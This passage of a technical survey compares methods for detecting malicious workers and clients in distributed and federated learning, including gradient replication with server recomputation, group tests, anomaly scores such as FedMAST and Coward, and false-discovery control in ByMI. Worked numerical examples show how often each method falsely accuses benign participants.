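*Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) needs only s + 1 copies of each gradient because the server computes a few gradients itself. At least one benign worker computes each gradient, so attackers cannot change a result without causing a disagreement. Two workers plus one recomputation is the case s = 1.

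The server doesn't have to repeat a worker's whole task. Suppose two workers each add up the same eight gradients, which are single numbers for simplicity. Worker 1 reports a total of 36 and worker 2 a total of 40. The server narrows down the dispute by halving:

1. It asks both workers for the sum of the first four gradients. Both answer 10, so they disagree about the last four.
2. It asks for the sum of the fifth and sixth. Both answer 11, so they disagree about the seventh or eighth.
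3. It asks for the seventh. Worker 1 answers 7 and worker 2 answers 11.
4. It computes the seventh gradient and gets 7, so worker 2 is malicious.

An attacker cannot avoid detection by changing its answers during the search. The server calculates the other half of each sum by subtraction, so the search always ends at a single gradient on which the two workers disagree. For a thousand gradients, the server needs to ask each worker ten such questions and do one computation itself.

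More copies mean fewer recomputations. With s + u copies, every gradient has at least u benign workers, so any answer that fewer than u workers give must be wrong. Attackers who want to avoid immediate exposure must therefore lie in groups of at least u, and each recomputation exposes at least one such group. The server needs at most s/u recomputations, rounded down. Hofmeister and colleagues prove that no scheme can guarantee fewer if it divides the workers into separate groups with identical tasks. With up to four attackers, the limits are:

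| Copies of each gradient | Recomputations at most |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 (as in DRACO) | 0 |

These limits apply to one round, but they also hold for the whole of training if the server expels every worker it exposes and no others turn malicious later, because each recomputation removes at least u attackers. The server's own work is then negligible, and nearly all the overhead comes from having several workers do the same computation.

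### Overlapping sets of workers

*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) describes a method that assigns tasks to overlapping sets of workers, so that the server can combine evidence from different tasks. The method works for any task with a definite answer. One example has eight workers, up to four attackers and six copies of each task, so u is 2. Workers 2 to 7 do task B, and workers 3 to 8 do task C.

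Suppose workers 3 and 4 agree with each other on both tasks but contradict everyone else. If they were benign, workers 2, 5, 6 and 7, who contradict them on task B, and worker 8, who contradicts them on task C, would all be malicious. That makes five attackers, one more than the assumed maximum, so the server can conclude without recomputing anything that workers 3 and 4 are malicious. If the same six workers had done both tasks, workers 3 and 4 would have contradicted the same four workers each time, and the server could not have ruled out that those four were the attackers.

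Attackers can avoid this trap by lying about different tasks. Suppose workers 3 and 4 lie about task B, and workers 5 and 6 lie about task C. The server recomputes B and exposes workers 3 and 4. Two more attackers may remain, so the server can't tell whether workers 5 and 6 or workers 7 and 8 are lying about C. It has to recompute C as well, and the overlap has saved no recomputation.

The full procedure has three parts:

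1. The server accuses workers whose answer to a task has fewer than u supporters.
2. It recomputes the task with the most disagreement, removes the workers this exposes, and repeats both steps until no task has more than u dissenters.
3. It compares the remaining disputes in pairs, as in the example, and recomputes only those it cannot resolve by logic.

Rajesh and colleagues calculate the number of recomputations for cyclic allocations, in which each task goes to a run of neighbouring workers and each run starts one place after the last. If there are λ times as many tasks as workers, for a whole number λ, the server needs at most the smaller of

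s/u and (s + u + 1)/(u + 1/λ),

both rounded down, and no procedure can guarantee fewer for this allocation. With 30 workers, ten attackers and 11 copies of each task, the first limit is always ten. The second is six for 30 tasks and eight for 60, but for 150 tasks it is also ten, and the benefit of overlap has disappeared.

For each task, one worker can send the full result while the others only report whether they agree with it. In the example with eight workers and six tasks, this reduces the number of full results sent from 36 to at most eight, although it may take more rounds of messages.

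### Workers who err only some of the time

A worker that returns wrong results only occasionally can pass many checks. *Probabilistic Group Testing in Distributed Computing with Attacked Workers* (Jain, Cardone and Mohajer, 2023) addresses this case for servers that multiply a large matrix by many vectors, one in each time slot. L of the n workers are unreliable. In each slot, an unreliable worker returns a wrong result with probability α, independently of the other workers and of its own behavior in earlier slots.

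Their scheme checks workers' results without copying tasks. For example, the server cuts the matrix into two halves and gives one to worker 1, the other to worker 2, and their sum to worker 3. All three multiply what they have by the same vector, so worker 3's result should equal the sum of the other two. If the results are 4, 7 and 12, at least one worker is wrong, but the check doesn't show which, so it is a group test on three workers. Together they do one and a half times the necessary work, whereas doing every task twice would double it.

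The full scheme uses many such checks, each on a small random group of workers. The server chooses the groups first and then mixes the parts of the matrix so that correct results pass every check. Together, the checks form a sparse parity-check matrix, in which most entries are zero. FedGT uses a parity-check matrix only to assign workers to groups, but here the server also carries out the checks. In the exact arithmetic that Jain and colleagues assume, a group without errors always passes. A group with errors passes only if the errors cancel, which is very unlikely when they are independent. The scheme assumes that workers don't collude, because colluding workers could make their errors cancel on purpose.

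Testing a worker repeatedly in the same slot helps little, because a worker that computed correctly in that slot will look benign in every test. The server therefore spreads its tests over a number of slots proportional to (log n)/α. It gives a worker a point for each slot in which all of the worker's groups fail the check, and a small fraction of a point for each slot in which the worker is in no group. It then accuses workers whose points reach a threshold, much like the noisy version of COMP.

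Jain and colleagues prove that

450 × (1 + β) × L × ln(n)/α

tests are enough to identify exactly the right workers, except with a probability of about n^(−β). The organiser can choose any β above zero. If unreliable workers err half as often, the limit doubles.

The constant is so large that this guarantee is useless for small systems. With n workers, M checks leave only n − M workers' worth of useful computation, so M must be smaller than n. Even with β = 1 and a single unreliable worker who errs in every slot, this requires more than about 8,100 workers. Fewer checks may be enough in practice, because the formula is only an upper bound.

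Once the server has identified the unreliable workers, it can correct their results. If worker 2 is the unreliable one in the example, its correct result is 12 − 4 = 8.

### Approximate answers

The check on workers 1, 2 and 3 works because matrix multiplication preserves sums, which neural networks do not, so their gradients need a different method. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that gives approximate results for a wide range of functions. The server mixes its data with random noise to protect privacy and sends each worker a different mixture. Each worker runs the model on its mixture, and the server interpolates from the results to estimate what the model would have produced on the original data.

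Two sets of benign workers now lead to slightly different estimates, so a disagreement no longer proves that anyone is wrong. If every estimate were within a distance E of the true answer, two benign estimates could differ by at most 2E. But the worst-case value of E is usually far above the actual error, and a threshold of 2E would let many attackers through. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues set the threshold by a trial run, which they call a bootstrap:

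1. The server takes a small part of the encoded data and does all the workers' computations on it itself, so every result is correct.
2. It divides these results into groups, makes an estimate from each, and records the largest discrepancy, D.
3. It sets the threshold at a × D, where a is at least 1 and provides a safety margin.

During training, the server forms overlapping pools that each contain 5% to 20% of the workers. A pool fails if its estimate differs from a reference value by more than the threshold. A decoder that tolerates wrong test results then lists the suspected workers, and the server recomputes its estimate without them.

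As in other group tests, large pools provide little information when there are many attackers. The threshold may also become outdated, because the trial uses the model from before training. If benign estimates later differ more than they did in the trial, clean pools will fail the test.

Martínez-Luaña and colleagues point out that the decoder's settings must balance the risk of removing benign workers, which makes the interpolation less accurate, against the risk of missing attackers, which leaves their influence in the model. They report only the model's accuracy, not the rate of either error. In a test on handwritten digits in which some workers added random noise to their results, accuracy without a defence was about 62% to 63%. With the defence it was 96% to 98% over five rounds, about the same as without an attack. The server must have removed most of the harmful influence, but it may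 also have removed many benign workers. Random noise is a crude attack, and an attacker who stays just below the threshold would be harder to find.

### When benign workers come under suspicion again

Exact comparison can fail even if every worker runs the same program on the same data. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and different types of chip may use different routines. Three benign workers could return three different gradients, and the server's own recomputation might match none of them. The server can require identical hardware and a fixed order of operations, which may slow down training. It can also ignore small differences, but attackers can then introduce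 errors of that size undetected.

*Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (Borah, Harshan and Sharma, 2026) analyses how rounding affects a related kind of coded computing. In its main example, which has 21 workers, the server could locate up to five attackers without error if the arithmetic were exact. The server calculates a value for each worker that should be zero only for attackers, and accuses the workers with the smallest values. Rounding errors can push a benign worker's value below an attacker's, so that the server accuses the benign worker and misses the attacker.

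The risk depends on which encoded share of the data each worker receives. Borah and colleagues assume that the server already knows a set of 12 unreliable workers that includes all the attackers. The server makes fewer mistakes if it evaluates its code for these workers at well-separated points. However, the assignment that best protects the data from curious workers places most of these points close together, so the server has to compromise between privacy and correct accusations.

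The number of attackers can also exceed the design's limit. If three of the five workers in a DRACO group collude, they win the vote and the server accuses the two benign ones. Inference from overlapping tasks can fail in the same way. In the example with eight workers, the server accused workers 3 and 4 only because it had ruled out five attackers. If there were five, workers 3 and 4 might be benign.

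Recomputation doesn't have this weakness, because a worker whose answer contradicts the server's own correct result is wrong however many attackers there are. Attackers who hold every copy of a task can agree on a false answer and escape notice, but the server will not accuse anyone benign. An organiser who wants to avoid false accusations can therefore confirm each accusation by recomputing the task before expelling the worker.

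### The cost compared with group tests

Suppose that 15 participants process 15 batches per round and up to two of them are malicious. Group tests on aggregates, as in FedGT, need no repeated training, but replication repeats every gradient in every round:

| Method | Gradient computations per round | Over 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| FedGT | 15 | 450 |
| Three copies, with recomputation | 45, plus at most 2 by the server | 1,350, plus at most 2 |
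| DRACO | 75 | 2,250 |

The second row assumes that the server expels the attackers it exposes. For five attackers, the number of copies needed rises to six with recomputation and to 11 with majority votes.

Replication takes far more computation than FedGT, but if its assumptions hold, it identifies every worker whose wrong answer would have changed the result and accuses nobody else. FedGT cannot guarantee this even with error-free tests.

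The choice usually depends on who holds the data. Replication requires several workers to see the same examples, and recomputation requires the server to see them too. Hospitals that are not allowed to share patient records can use neither. When the server holds the data, replication catches faulty computation but not faulty data, because if the labels are wrong, all benign workers will return the same harmful gradient.

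## How group tests compare with scoring each participant

Clients that keep their data private cannot repeat one another's computations, but the server can still judge them individually if privacy rules let it see each update. It calculates an anomaly score for each client, which measures how unusual the client's update is, and accuses the clients whose scores stand out. Individual scoring avoids the dilution and guilt by association of group tests, but it can still produce many false accusations.

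### From an update to an accusation

Most scores measure one or more of the following:

- **Distance.** Multi-Krum, for example, looks at how far an update lies from its nearest neighbours.
- **Direction.** A defence called Flame rejects updates that point too far away from the others. FoolsGold does the opposite and suspects clients whose updates are too similar, because colluding attackers tend to push the same way.
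- **Behaviour.** The server runs each client's model on test examples. DeepSight compares the models' predictions as well as their parameters.

The server then needs a cut-off. An ordinary standard deviation is a poor yardstick, because an extreme update inflates it. Suppose five updates have lengths 8, 9, 10, 11 and 20. Their mean is 11.6 and their standard deviation 4.3, so the longest update is less than two standard deviations above the mean. FedMAST, the defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, uses medians instead:

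score = (value − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median. In the example, the median is 10, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 10, and their median is 1. The longest update's score is its distance, 10, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. This gives 6.7, well above a typical cut-off of three.

FedMAST takes 22 such measurements of each update and combines them into three scores. It normally rejects an update when at least two of these scores exceed the cut-off. A separate score tracks slow changes in a client's updates from round to round.

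The server can cluster the updates instead of using a cut-off, but it still has to choose which cluster to accept. When the updates form two clear clusters, FedMAST accepts the one nearer to the updates it accepted in earlier rounds.

### Why unusual data looks like an attack

All these scores measure how unusual an update is, but benign updates can be unusual too. A clinic that mostly sees melanomas will pull the shared model towards melanoma, and a client with a lot of data may change the model more than others. Differences between benign clients also raise the cut-off, which helps attackers. If the four shorter updates in the example had lengths 4, 7, 10 and 13, the MAD would be 3, and the update of length 20 would score only 2.2 and pass. If a benign client with a large, one-sided dataset sent an update of length 25 instead, it would score 3.4 and the server would reject it.

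*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the server misjudged benign clients more often if their updates were longer and varied more in length. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 images very unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Some benign clients had both a large dataset and a very uneven mix of classes. The malicious client was typical in both respects, and its updates were slightly shorter than most benign ones.

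They then compared seven detection methods against one attacker among the ten clients in each round. The table shows results for five of them on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Method | Attacker caught, mild skew | Benign rejected, mild skew | Attacker caught, severe skew | Benign rejected, severe skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 93.5 | 34.1 | 57.5 | 38.1 |
| Flame | 99.0 | 33.4 | 62.0 | 37.5 |
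| DeepSight | 74.0 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 44.8 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 97.5 | 23.0 | 93.0 | 31.0 |
| Coward | 99.0 | 3.9 | 99.0 | 9.6 |

With severe skew, Flame missed more than a third of the malicious updates and rejected more than a third of the benign ones. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, its detection rate fell from 100% to 9%.

Multi-Krum makes false accusations because it keeps a fixed number of updates each round and rejects the rest. On EMNIST, it rejected 22.2% of benign updates when it caught every attack and 32.3% when it caught 9% of attacks. Both figures correspond to three rejections per round. With one attacker among ten clients, at least two of the three rejected updates must be benign, however good the scoring is.

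The last two methods in the table check whether a pattern planted by the server has survived training, instead of looking for outliers. In Coward, the server uses images unrelated to the task to plant a harmless backdoor, or watermark, in the shared model before sending it out. A client that trains its own backdoor tends to overwrite the watermark, while ordinary training mostly preserves it. The server rejects any model that recognises less than 5% of the watermarked images. In BackdoorIndicator, the server also plants a pattern, but preserving it is a sign of an attack, so benign models that happen to give the expected answers come under suspicion.

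Coward is much less sensitive to skewed data, but benign clients with very one-sided data sometimes lose the watermark too. Raising the cut-off from 1% to 20% increased the share of rejected benign updates from 1.3% to 13.9%, while detection stayed at 98% or more. The method also applies only to backdoors. A client that shifts its labels plants no backdoor, so it may leave the watermark intact.

### False accusations that fall on the same clients

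FedMAST's false rejections fall disproportionately on a few clients. The most difficult attack was layer-wise gradient alignment, in which malicious clients make each layer of their update point in a similar direction to benign updates. Under this attack, FedMAST rejected 24.4% to 29.4% of benign updates across three levels of data unevenness. For the five data partitions with the most false rejections, the rate was 82% to 93%.

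An organiser who inspected only the mix of labels would not have known which clients to protect. In the most uneven setting, the largest class made up 43.3% of the images in the worst-affected partitions, compared with 45.9% overall.

In a separate test without the score for slow changes, FedMAST caught only 30% of malicious updates instead of nearly all, but still rejected 25% of benign ones, so better detection does not fully explain its false rejections. The rival methods did worse in the main experiment. Flame rejected 26% of benign updates and AlignIns, which compares the directions of updates, rejected 65%. Neither stopped the backdoor.

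In that experiment, with milder skew, FedMAST caught 92.3% of malicious updates and rejected 23.8% of benign ones. In a round with three attackers and seven benign clients, that is an average of 2.8 correct rejections and 1.7 false ones, so nearly four in ten rejections are false. The shared model's accuracy barely changed, going from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end in the most uneven setting.

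### Learning the weights

FedLAW, the method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, replaces the cut-off with an optimisation. In each round, the server applies a tentative update, asks the clients for the new loss and gradients on their data, and adjusts each client's weight in the average to reduce the overall loss. Only a limited number of clients can have a weight above zero. Benign updates tend to reinforce one another, so attackers usually end up with zero weight.

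That limit fixes the minimum number of exclusions in advance. If the organiser expects 20 attackers among 200 clients and allows 180 nonzero weights, the server must exclude at least 20 clients even if there are no attackers. If it excludes exactly as many clients as there are attackers, it excludes one benign client for every attacker it misses, so precision equals recall. The earlier result, with precision and recall both at 0.7, fits this pattern.

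With 40% malicious clients who had swapped labels in moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, against 62.2% for the best rival. Some of the rivals used bucketing, which averages updates in random groups before applying a robust rule. Under a combined attack on MNIST, more uneven data lowered the accuracy of RFA by more than 31%, both with and without bucketing. Averaging in groups does not remove the problem of uneven data, at least when the server does not try to identify the contaminated groups.

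### Making a false alarm less costly

A two-stage check can reduce false accusations. The server first tests whether an attack is under way, for instance by comparing the combined update with those of earlier rounds, and scores individual clients only if it detects one. Suppose 15 benign clients train for 100 rounds and the score wrongly flags 5% of them each round. Scoring every round produces 75 false flags. If the first stage raises a false alarm in only five rounds, and the errors in the two stages are independent, the two-stage check produces fewer than four. The first stage could also run under secure aggregation, so the server would open individual updates only after an alarm.

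But the first stage is itself a group test on all 15 clients, so it dilutes an attacker's update the most. In the earlier example, where an attacker's update lies four standard deviations from the benign mean, this test would detect a lone attacker in only 27% of rounds. It is therefore better suited to strong or coordinated attacks.

The server can also respond to a suspicious signal without expelling anyone. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, do this for pipeline training, in which each worker holds only some of a model's layers and passes its results to the next worker. Trusted computers between the stages check these signals:

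1. During a warm-up with benign workers only, each checking computer builds a running average of the signals at its stage.
2. It then measures each new signal's distance from the average in four ways. It flags a signal if any of these distances differs too much from the recent median.
3. It adjusts the thresholds to keep the rate of false alarms at a chosen level, for example below 1%.
4. When it flags a worker, it sends a stored average of earlier gradients back through the pipeline in place of the suspect signal, so training continues.
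5. It bans the worker after five violations, or at once for an extreme deviation. A hundred consecutive clean steps cancel one violation.

A single false alarm thus loses a little training information but does not get a worker banned. Over time, a benign worker's risk of being banned depends on the false-alarm rate. If benign workers trigger alarms independently in 0.1% of steps, 100 clean steps follow an alarm 90% of the time, and violations rarely accumulate. At 1%, this happens only 37% of the time. Violations then arise faster than clean periods cancel them, so most benign workers would eventually be banned in a long training run.

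Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.9 in systems of up to 176 workers, though weak attacks are more likely to escape detection. They note that duplicating all the work guarantees detection but uses half of the computing resources. Their method avoids most of that extra computation, but it relies on benign workers producing similar signals. This is easier to arrange when workers draw batches from a shared dataset than when, for example, each hospital trains on its own patients' data.

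An organiser can also use substitution with group tests. If a group tests positive, the server can leave its sum out of that round and wait for more evidence before accusing any member. SAFELearning similarly replaces a suspicious group's sum with the current global model.

### Controlling the share of false accusations

The methods so far at most limit how often a benign client is flagged. A limit on the share of accusations that are false is more useful to an organiser about to expel someone. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, aim for such a limit with a procedure called ByMI. Their system has no server, so each participant, or node, exchanges updates with its neighbours and decides which of them to cut off.

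1. The nodes first train with a robust averaging rule until their models nearly agree. They keep some of their data aside.
2. Each node splits this data at random into two halves, computes a gradient from each, and sends both to its neighbours.
3. The receiving node estimates the typical gradient, ĝ, from the neighbours' first halves, using a method that tolerates outliers.
4. It subtracts ĝ from both of a neighbour's gradients, g₁ and g₂, and multiplies the results. In the simplest version, the score is S = (g₁ − ĝ) · (g₂ − ĝ), where the dot means multiplying the entries pairwise and adding up the products.

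A benign neighbour's gradients differ from ĝ only by chance. The two halves contain different examples, so the deviations are unrelated and the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. A malicious neighbour's gradients deviate in the same direction both times, so its score is large and positive.

The negative scores therefore show roughly how many benign neighbours have equally large positive ones. For a target share α, the node chooses the smallest threshold r for which

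(number of scores at or below −r) / (number of scores at or above r) ≤ α,

and accuses every neighbour with a score of at least r. Suppose the target is 20% and eleven neighbours score −2, −1, −0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5, 2.5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With r just above 1, six scores lie above r and one lies below −r, which gives an estimated false share of 1/6, or 17%. No smaller r meets the target, so the node accuses six neighbours. If only the four with scores of 6 or more are malicious, the true share is 2/6, or 33%. The estimate is rough when there are few neighbours.

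The rule can also fail when nobody is malicious. The score furthest from zero is then as likely to be positive as negative, and if it is positive, the node accuses the neighbour with that score. At least half the time, there will be one or more false accusations.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the share stays close to the target if each node has enough data and enough malicious neighbours. They give (log m)³ as an example of enough in a network of m nodes, which is about 126 for 150 nodes. With fewer malicious neighbours, their bound on the number of false accusations is 2(log m)³, or about 250, which is more than the 150 nodes in the network, so the theory guarantees little for small networks.

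The experiments used 150 nodes, each linked to about half of the others, with image data distributed evenly. In most settings, the procedure detected nearly all malicious nodes. The target for the share of false accusations was 20%, but the measured share ranged from 3.6% to 42.8%, depending on the attack, the dataset and the warm-up method. It exceeded the target in 16 of 54 settings, most often when attackers were rare: ten of the 18 settings with 10% malicious nodes, five of the 18 with 20%, and one of the 18 with 30%.

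ByMI also assumes that all benign nodes draw their data from the same distribution, and Zhang and colleagues leave heterogeneous data for future work. Splitting the data removes errors caused by chance, but a hospital with unusual patients will have them in both halves, so its two deviations will agree and its score will be large and positive.

### Could the same rule work for groups?

Each client could send two updates, one from each half of its data, and secure aggregation could give the server two sums per group. The server could then score groups instead of clients. This is mathematically possible, but it would be of little use in a small consortium.

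With only eight groups, a single score below −r means that at least five must lie above r to meet a 20% target. Groups that share members have related scores, which makes the negative scores a less reliable guide to the positive ones. Dilution also weakens the signal more, because the score multiplies two diluted deviations. For groups of size k, a lone attacker's average score, relative to the spread of scores for clean groups, falls in proportion to 1/k instead of 1/√k.

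The rule would also limit the wrong quantity, because a low share of false positives among groups does not mean a low share among accused participants. In the earlier example with 100 participants in separate groups of five, error-free tests produced no false positives, but the organiser accused on average 17.6 benign participants along with five attackers, so 78% of the accusations were false.

An organiser who repeats the tests with new random groups could split the rounds instead of the data. For each client, the server would average the group results separately for odd and even rounds, subtract the typical result from each average, and multiply the two differences. A benign client that often shared a group with attackers in the odd rounds would probably not do so in the even rounds, so its score would be positive or negative by chance. The organiser could then apply the threshold to individual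 clients, as intended. This suggestion would need testing. It would require many clients and rounds, and it would not protect clients with unusual data.

### The two approaches side by side

A server that has all 15 individual updates can calculate the eight group averages of the FedGT layout, so it could detect anything a group test can. Grouping offers privacy, because the server cannot recover the individual updates from the eight averages alone. It also reduces the number of tests, which helps if each test takes a lot of computation.

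The table compares the approaches for 15 clients, using FedGT's layout as the example group test. The detection rates come from the earlier calculation, with 5% of clean updates or groups wrongly flagged.

| | Score for each client | Group test |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from one attacker | Δ/σ | Δ/(σ√k) |
| Chance of detecting it when Δ = 4σ | 99% | 64% in a group of four |
| Number of tests | 15 | 8 |
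| What the server sees | every update | sums of at least four updates |
| Blame by association | none directly | benign members of contaminated groups |
| Benign client with unusual data | may be accused | may be accused, and casts suspicion on its groups |
| Attackers tolerated | usually fewer than half | up to 5 of 15 |
| Updates sent in a test round | usually 15 | 32, all masked |

Heterogeneous data harms both approaches, but with group tests the harm reaches more participants. In the earlier example with five very unusual benign participants, about half of the group tests' false accusations fell on other benign participants. Scoring each participant would have put mainly the unusual ones at risk of false accusation.

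Outlier scoring and group tests can each handle only a limited number of attackers, but for different reasons. Outlier scoring fails when attackers are too common to stand out. In a test by Li and colleagues in which all attackers planted the same backdoor, Flame caught every attacker when they made up 30% of the clients, but only 21.5% of them when they made up 50%. Coward, which doesn't depend on a benign majority, still caught every attacker at 70%, but wrongly rejected 11.2% of benign updates. Group tests can fail when attackers make up well under half of the clients, because every group may already contain one.

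Saving computation is rarely a reason to prefer group tests. FedMAST added 9.1% to the running time, or about 2.7 seconds per round, and no communication. Running fewer tests saves computation if each test runs a large model on many examples, but the additional secure aggregations may outweigh that saving.

### When group methods scored higher

Group methods have still outperformed individual scores in some experiments. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images with seven attackers, Quality Inference, which used groups, did far better than scoring each client by cosine similarity. FedGT also protected the horse class on CIFAR-10 much better than Multi-Krum, which uses the distances between individual updates.

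In both cases the group method tested performance on correctly labelled images, whereas the individual scores were based only on comparing updates with one another. These images remain a good standard even when nearly half the clients are malicious, and testing on them can reveal an attack on one class that barely changes the update.

A server that saw every update could run the same performance test on each client's model. That would avoid dilution, but a benign client with very few pictures of horses may produce a model that recognises horses badly, and so fail the test. Group testing has an advantage here, because averaging the client's update with three others can hide this weakness. A server that saw every update could get the same benefit by averaging each one with several different sets of others, and it could form as many of these groups as it liked without further communication.
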